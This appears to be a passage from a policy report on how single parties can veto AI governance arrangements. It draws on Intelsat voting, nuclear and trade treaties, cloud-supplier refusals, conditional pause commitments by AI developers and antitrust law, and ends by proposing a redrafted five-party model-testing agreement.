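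Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so the United States could pass such a decision with their support, and European members could only delay it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously, perhaps because everyone knew what would happen if they held out.

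In return for this favourable start, the United States had promised to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped its share at 40 per cent.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model to a joint project to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy an AI model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any decision by itself, while it would take four of the other founders to block a major one.

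The draft treaty text attached to the proposal requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, which could remove most of the allies' power. The eight founders other than the United States would hold 15 per cent between them. If only founders' shares counted, as they might before the project sold any others, the United States would have 78 per cent and could make these decisions alone.

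The proposal would also give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches in the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The models would be encrypted, and six founders would have to consent to unlocking them. Forethought does not specify whether one founder could use a kill switch alone. If so, even the smallest shareholder would have an access veto over the whole project. If each of nine founders independently had a 2 per cent chance of using its switch in a given year, the chance of a shutdown that year would be about 17 per cent.

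Allies would also have more bargaining power than in 1964, when the United States had the technology to build the satellites without them. Forethought expects that the United States will find a joint project more attractive because it now depends on foreign chip suppliers, but that this dependence may also slow negotiations.

Weighted votes do little to settle the rivalry between the United States and China, which the MIRI draft addresses. The Soviet Union never joined early Intelsat, and the competing system it launched in 1971 stayed small. Forethought would invite China to join, but not as a founder. China already has strong AI developers, so it would have much less reason than the original allies to accept an American majority.

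### Whose caution sets the limit

The case for keeping vetoes is strongest when the rules are built into the chips, because a coalition that controlled the rules could cripple another country's computing. Aarne and Petrie argue that requiring every approver's signature keeps one group from using safety rules for its political goals. A larger, more varied set of approvers gives more protection. Major states would also be reluctant to install the chips without that protection.

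Aarne and Petrie accept that if every party must sign a restriction, the most risk-tolerant one sets the limit. Suppose three states share a training limit of 10²⁶ operations, and their preferred limits are 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. If all three must agree to a change, the third state refuses any reduction, so the limit stays at 10²⁶. If two signatures were enough, the first two states could lower it to 10²⁵. When approval must be unanimous, adding approvers makes it more likely that one of them will be content with a dangerous limit.

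The same rule favours the most cautious state if the starting limit is strict. If the three states had begun at 10²⁴, the first could have blocked every increase. Aarne and Petrie discuss a "ratchet" of this kind, in which the rules start very restrictive, perhaps after a serious accident, and can only become looser. They consider it a serious drawback that the approvers could not add a restriction when they discovered a new danger. A limit measured in computing operations also loosens without a vote as algorithms improve, so even a strict starting limit would protect the cautious state only temporarily.

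Expiring rules give cautious states another way to press for a lower limit. In the three-state example, the risk-tolerant state needs one other signature to extend the limit of 10²⁶. The other two could both refuse to sign and let the chips lock unless it accepted a stricter limit. Aarne and Petrie mention that some people might welcome this leverage as a way to force greater safety. The threat would work only if the risk-tolerant state expected to lose more from a shutdown than the other two did.

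In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) would let an expert panel or a regulator set the limits instead of giving each state a veto. They point out that the European Commission can already update the computing threshold in the EU AI Act without a full vote of the European Parliament. But courts can enforce EU law on member states, while the United States or China could ignore a panel's decision unless that country had already given up control of its chips.

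## Agreement terms that keep one refusal from stopping everyone

A four-of-five voting rule would end cloud provider C's veto over the joint testing agreement, but C could still switch off the machines that run the tests. Moving the decision to a body without C wouldn't prevent that either. In 2003, NATO could send the plans for defending Turkey to a committee without France because the plans needed nothing that only France could supply.

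Parties can address a voting veto by changing how many consents a decision needs. If one party can instead block the agreement by refusing access or permission, the others have to arrange in advance what happens after a refusal, which usually means spending money or giving up some protection against a real danger.

### Treaties that wait for particular states

Most treaties bind nobody until enough states have ratified them, and the choice of threshold can let a single state stop a treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by all 44 states named in an annex. These states had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. If each had independently had a 98 per cent chance of ratifying, the treaty would have had about a 41 per cent chance of taking effect.

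The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature. Nearly 180 states have ratified it, but it still needs ratification from nine of the 44 states that must all ratify it: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, the United States and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The signatories set up most of the planned monitoring stations anyway, and the stations detected all six North Korean tests. But the signatories cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect.

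The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 could take effect once any 40 states ratified it, so no single state could delay it. It took effect in March 1999, 15 months after it opened for signature, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left because they feared Russia, which had kept its mines. A low threshold works well for a treaty that is useful even if some important states stay out. It works less well for a ban on dangerous AI training, because those who comply may fall behind those who don't.

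The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed 55 ratifications to take effect, including from industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. At first, no country could block it alone. But the United States, with 36 per cent, refused to ratify in 2001, which gave Russia, with 17 per cent, the power to block the protocol and to bargain over ratifying it. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

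### Decisions that stand unless everyone objects

Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. The WTO reversed the rule. A ruling now takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, so in practice nobody can block one.

This rule is safe only if someone impartial has already examined the decision. Suppose the five parties used it for their own proposals, and each had a 30 per cent chance of backing a harmful one. Because a proposal would need only one supporter, a harmful one would pass 83 per cent of the time. The rule would work better for carrying out testing body T's findings than for choosing which models to release.

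The WTO also left a way for one member to block appeals. A member that lost a case could appeal to a body of seven judges, three of whom heard each case, but appointing a judge still needed every member's consent. The United States complained that the judges exceeded their powers and missed deadlines, and from 2017 it blocked all new appointments. By 11 December 2019 only one judge was left, too few to hear an appeal. A losing member could then stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that could not decide. Indonesia did this in 2022 after the European Union won a case against Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports.

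In 2020 the EU and a group of other WTO members agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators instead of the Appellate Body. WTO rules already allowed arbitration by consent, so the United States could not block the arrangement. China, Japan, Brazil, Canada and Britain now belong to it, and in 2022 its arbitrators settled a dispute between Colombia and the EU over frozen fries. The United States, India and Indonesia have not joined, so it does not bind them.

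An AI agreement could avoid this gap by keeping judges in office until their successors take office, or by letting a named outsider fill a vacancy. The UN's model rules for commercial arbitration let an outsider choose an arbitrator if one side refuses to. Either term would have kept the appeals body running, but neither would have dealt with the American complaint about its rulings.

### When a supplier or government refuses

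Backup computing capacity is the most direct protection against a supplier refusing access. But the parties pay for machines they may never use, and the backup fails if the same problem affects both suppliers. A second cloud provider would not have helped Anthropic in June 2026, because the export order covered its models wherever they ran.

A backup protects against refusal only if it can do the job alone, and duplication can even add a veto. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply a security processor for the same AI chip, which might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost. In one version, the device locks unless both processors give the same output. That protects each bloc from hidden flaws in the other's processor, but it also lets either processor stop the chip.

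A longer notice period gives the other parties more time to find a replacement. It also keeps the supplier from quickly selling the capacity to someone else, so the supplier will probably charge for it. The notice period doesn't help if another clause allows immediate suspension, as happened to Parler. It can also help the party that a restriction is meant to limit. Chinese factories, for example, used the months before the Dutch export controls took effect to stock up on machines.

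A duty to continue service stops a supplier from using an interruption to win an argument. Under a similar rule in British building law, either side can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days, and both must comply with the decision until a court or arbitrator settles the dispute. With a duty to continue service, C would keep the tests running while it argued about its fee. C might then have to serve a customer that was not paying, so the customer should pay the disputed sum into an account that neither controls. The duty fails if C would rather pay damages than comply. It also needs an exception for danger, which C could abuse unless somebody else decided whether the danger was real.

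Software customers sometimes have a supplier deposit its source code with a third party, which releases it to them if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. A developer could deposit an encrypted model in the same way, with the key split so that any three of five holders could open it. But each deposit is another copy that thieves could try to steal, and it goes out of date when the developer improves the model. It also doesn't include machines to run the model or a licence to export it.

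Permission vetoes are harder to avoid, so the remedies mostly make refusals quicker and easier to challenge. Written reasons help others tell a safety objection from a bid for better terms, but they take time to prepare, and an agency can fill them with standard phrases or say that the evidence is secret. Publishing them can also help attackers, as a full account of how Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would have done. An independent reviewer should therefore see such evidence in confidence.

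A deadline keeps a party from blocking an agreement by not answering. American companies planning a large merger must usually notify the government and wait 30 days, after which they can go ahead if officials have not acted. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information. Meeting a deadline also takes staff time, and an overworked agency may refuse everything it has not read. If a tester does not respond in time about a potentially dangerous model, another tester should take over, and the model should not be treated as having passed.

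An appeal helps only if someone other than the original decision-maker hears it soon enough. Anthropic's appeal against the June order would have gone to an official whose superior had signed the order, and the models would have been offline in the meantime. Suspending every refusal during an appeal would be no better, because a developer with a dangerous model could appeal just to gain time. A short ban followed by a quick independent decision limits both problems, though the reviewer may have to decide with incomplete evidence.

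### Promises that bind once enough others join

These remedies assume that the parties have already agreed to something, but often each is waiting for the others. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. Anthropic warned in its new policy that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

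A conditional commitment binds a party only once enough others have made the same commitment. Suppose five developers are considering a slowdown. Each developer that slows down loses 4 in sales but makes the world safer, which is worth 2 to each of the five.

| Developers that slow down | Result for each of them | Result for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
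| 5 | 6 | – |

None of the five developers slows down alone. If the commitment binds only when all five have signed, each does best to sign, because a single refusal leaves everyone with 0. If it binds at three signatures, two developers stay out, since joining as the fourth would cut a developer's result from 6 to 4. A high threshold therefore discourages free-riding but gives every developer a veto. A low threshold lets the commitment survive a refusal, but developers can then do better by refusing.

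The choice of threshold matters most if one developer would lose more than the others by slowing down. Suppose the fifth developer would lose 12, perhaps because it is small and trying to catch up. It would refuse even if everyone else had signed. A threshold of five would then produce no slowdown, while a threshold of four would still leave the other developers with 4 each.

The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a similar criticism of an Anthropic pledge from June that applied only if every rival slowed down too. It says the pledge "never has to be kept" because one rival will always refuse. The criticism is fair if the condition covers every rival, but requiring fewer rivals to slow down would address it.

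The leading developers came closer to a common position on 12 September 2026. Amodei called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). They had not agreed on what a slower pace meant. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta responded without endorsing the call. A commitment that required every large American developer to join might therefore have stalled immediately.

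Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed to only one of them, admitting outside evaluators, without waiting for others. The other two were limits on the pace of development, which would need companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and a global slowdown, which would need authoritarian governments to cooperate.

On 30 November Anthropic announced two more measures of its own. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. The same day, OpenAI called for common standards so that companies that spend longer on safety do not lose out to faster rivals, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

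According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Because that gap is so small, no company is likely to delay alone for long. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either measure. METR's staff inside the company could probably check the dates, but a conditional commitment would need similar access at every developer that signed. Otherwise, each might suspect the others of continuing in secret.

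### Whether the rules need a law

Amodei now wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. He also wants Congress to let the government block training or release. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, as quoted by VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *AI leaders beg*. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a law because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

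Whether to exempt a reluctant developer depends on whether it could cause the disaster on its own. In the example with five developers, forcing the reluctant one to slow down would leave it worse off by 12 and make the five safer by only 10 in total, so exempting it would be slightly better. But if one careless developer could cause the disaster that the others were trying to prevent, the restraint of four would achieve nothing, while a law that bound all five would be worth 22 in total.

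The Trump adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. He argued that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses use. He has a point about costs, since audits costing $20 million a year would take 4 per cent of revenue from a developer earning $500 million and 0.1 per cent from one earning $20 billion.

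Size thresholds would partly answer this objection. Under Anthropic's June proposal, the rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Most makers of small custom models would be exempt, but a growing challenger just above the threshold would still pay proportionally more than OpenAI or Anthropic. Exemptions also pose a safety risk. VandeHei and Allen mention that safety advocates worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify.

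Sacks had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic's November delay partly meets that challenge, but a company that slows down alone cannot stop a rival from going faster.

A law would not need every developer's consent, but it would need the consent of Congress and the president, who could also block it. An American law also cannot bind Chinese developers. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Ryan (2026) argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that a closed coalition could not verify what happens outside it or expect excluded states to accept its rules. He wants the United Nations to start work on verification. That could give the rules wider support, but if the talks needed every government's agreement, a single government could block them, as with the test ban.

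### When rivals agree to slow down

A conditional commitment among competitors may also be illegal. American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a bare agreement among rivals to restrict output as illegal whatever its purpose. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts weigh its benefits against its harm to competition. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint promise to slow development as restricting output. Joint investment in safety research would carry less legal risk if each company still set its own timetable.

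The developers disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for some safety discussions, while OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the companies could discuss safety without one. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

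The disagreement is partly about what the companies want to coordinate. The government said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that this leaves open whether rivals can agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Developers could therefore warn each other about a flaw with little antitrust risk, but a promise to all wait 90 days is much harder to defend.

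Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, defends agreements to prevent a catastrophe on the grounds that they increase output in the end. But a good purpose may not make an agreement legal. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they cooperated on technology to clean exhaust gases and then agreed not to clean them better than the law required.

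Private plaintiffs can sue too, so a friendly government does not remove the risk of a lawsuit. Hetzscholdt's *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (2026) describes a suit filed on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division over an alleged pact to slow development. Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they sign it, though its answer would not bind other plaintiffs. A waiver from Congress would give more protection, but making the commitment depend on one would give Congress a permission veto over it.

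A law that required every developer to wait would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing among themselves. They can also lobby for such a law together, since American courts generally protect joint petitions to the government from antitrust claims.

### The five-party agreement, redrafted

Suppose the first draft of the testing agreement needed all five signatures to start and all five approvals for each new defender, and did not cover what would happen if a party withdrew. A new draft could contain these clauses:

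| Clause | New term | What one party can still block |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | The agreement starts once T, one developer and one cloud provider have signed. The others can join later. | T can prevent the start. Without G's licences, foreign defenders have to wait. |
| 2. New defenders | An approval stands unless two parties object in writing within 14 days. | A developer can withhold its own model from a defender. |
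| 3. Computing | C gives 180 days' notice and continues service during disputes. A reserve provider, D, stays ready. | Nothing for long, unless the same problem stops both C and D. |
| 4. Testing | T reports within six weeks. A second testing body takes over if T is late or withdraws. | Either body can refuse to clear a model it finds dangerous. |
| 5. Licences | G decides within 30 days and gives reasons. An independent reviewer hears appeals. | G can still refuse for a reason that the reviewer accepts. |
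| 6. Deposited models | If a developer leaves, existing defenders can use its deposited model for 60 more days. | The developer can stop updating it, and a testing body can end its use if it finds a danger. |
| 7. Urgent stop | Any party can suspend use of a model for seven days. A longer stop needs two more parties or a finding of danger by a testing body. | Any party can cause a week's delay. |

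Clause 1 limits G's veto to the part of the plan that needs G. Clause 5 is the weakest, because a government usually cannot give up its statutory powers by signing an agreement. The deadline and the appeal should therefore be in legislation, although G's lawmakers could still change it. Clause 7 needs a limit on repeated use, since a party could otherwise block a model indefinitely by stopping it every week on the same evidence.

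Clause 3 costs money. In the earlier bargaining example, having a substitute for C raised the others' share from 50 to 85. If keeping D ready costs them 10, they end up with 75, so the reserve is worth buying. Under the alternative rule that Binmore and colleagues tested, the others would get 70 and keep 60 after paying for D.

The reserve can also let the project go ahead in the version where the others must first spend 60. They would stay out without D, but D would leave them with a gain of 15.

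C loses more from the reserve than the others gain, because its share falls from 50 to 15. It could offer to accept 20 if the others did not hire D, which would leave them with 80 and save the 10 that hiring D would cost. They should accept only if C commits before they spend anything, and they would still need D if C might stop for reasons unrelated to price.

Some refusals should remain absolute, whatever the votes or deadlines:

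- **Findings:** nobody can make T sign a conclusion that it does not believe, or edit its report.
- **Weights:** nobody can make A or B publish a model's weights or hand them to defenders.
- **Unlawful acts:** no party has to do something that breaks the law that applies to it.
- **Catastrophic abilities:** if either testing body finds that a model gives usable help with making a biological weapon, nobody can release it until that body confirms that the developer has fixed the problem.

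A testing body's approval is worthless if others can force it to approve, and the parties cannot recall published weights by voting later. Under the last rule, A also cannot wait for T's deadline to pass and hope for a more lenient tester, because the second body cannot overturn T's finding.

A party can also demand more for lifting an absolute refusal than for lifting any other kind. The agreement should therefore forbid parties from accepting money, exclusivity or priority access in return for lifting an absolute refusal. The ban would be hard to enforce against G, which could lift its objection and receive an apparently unrelated favour months later.
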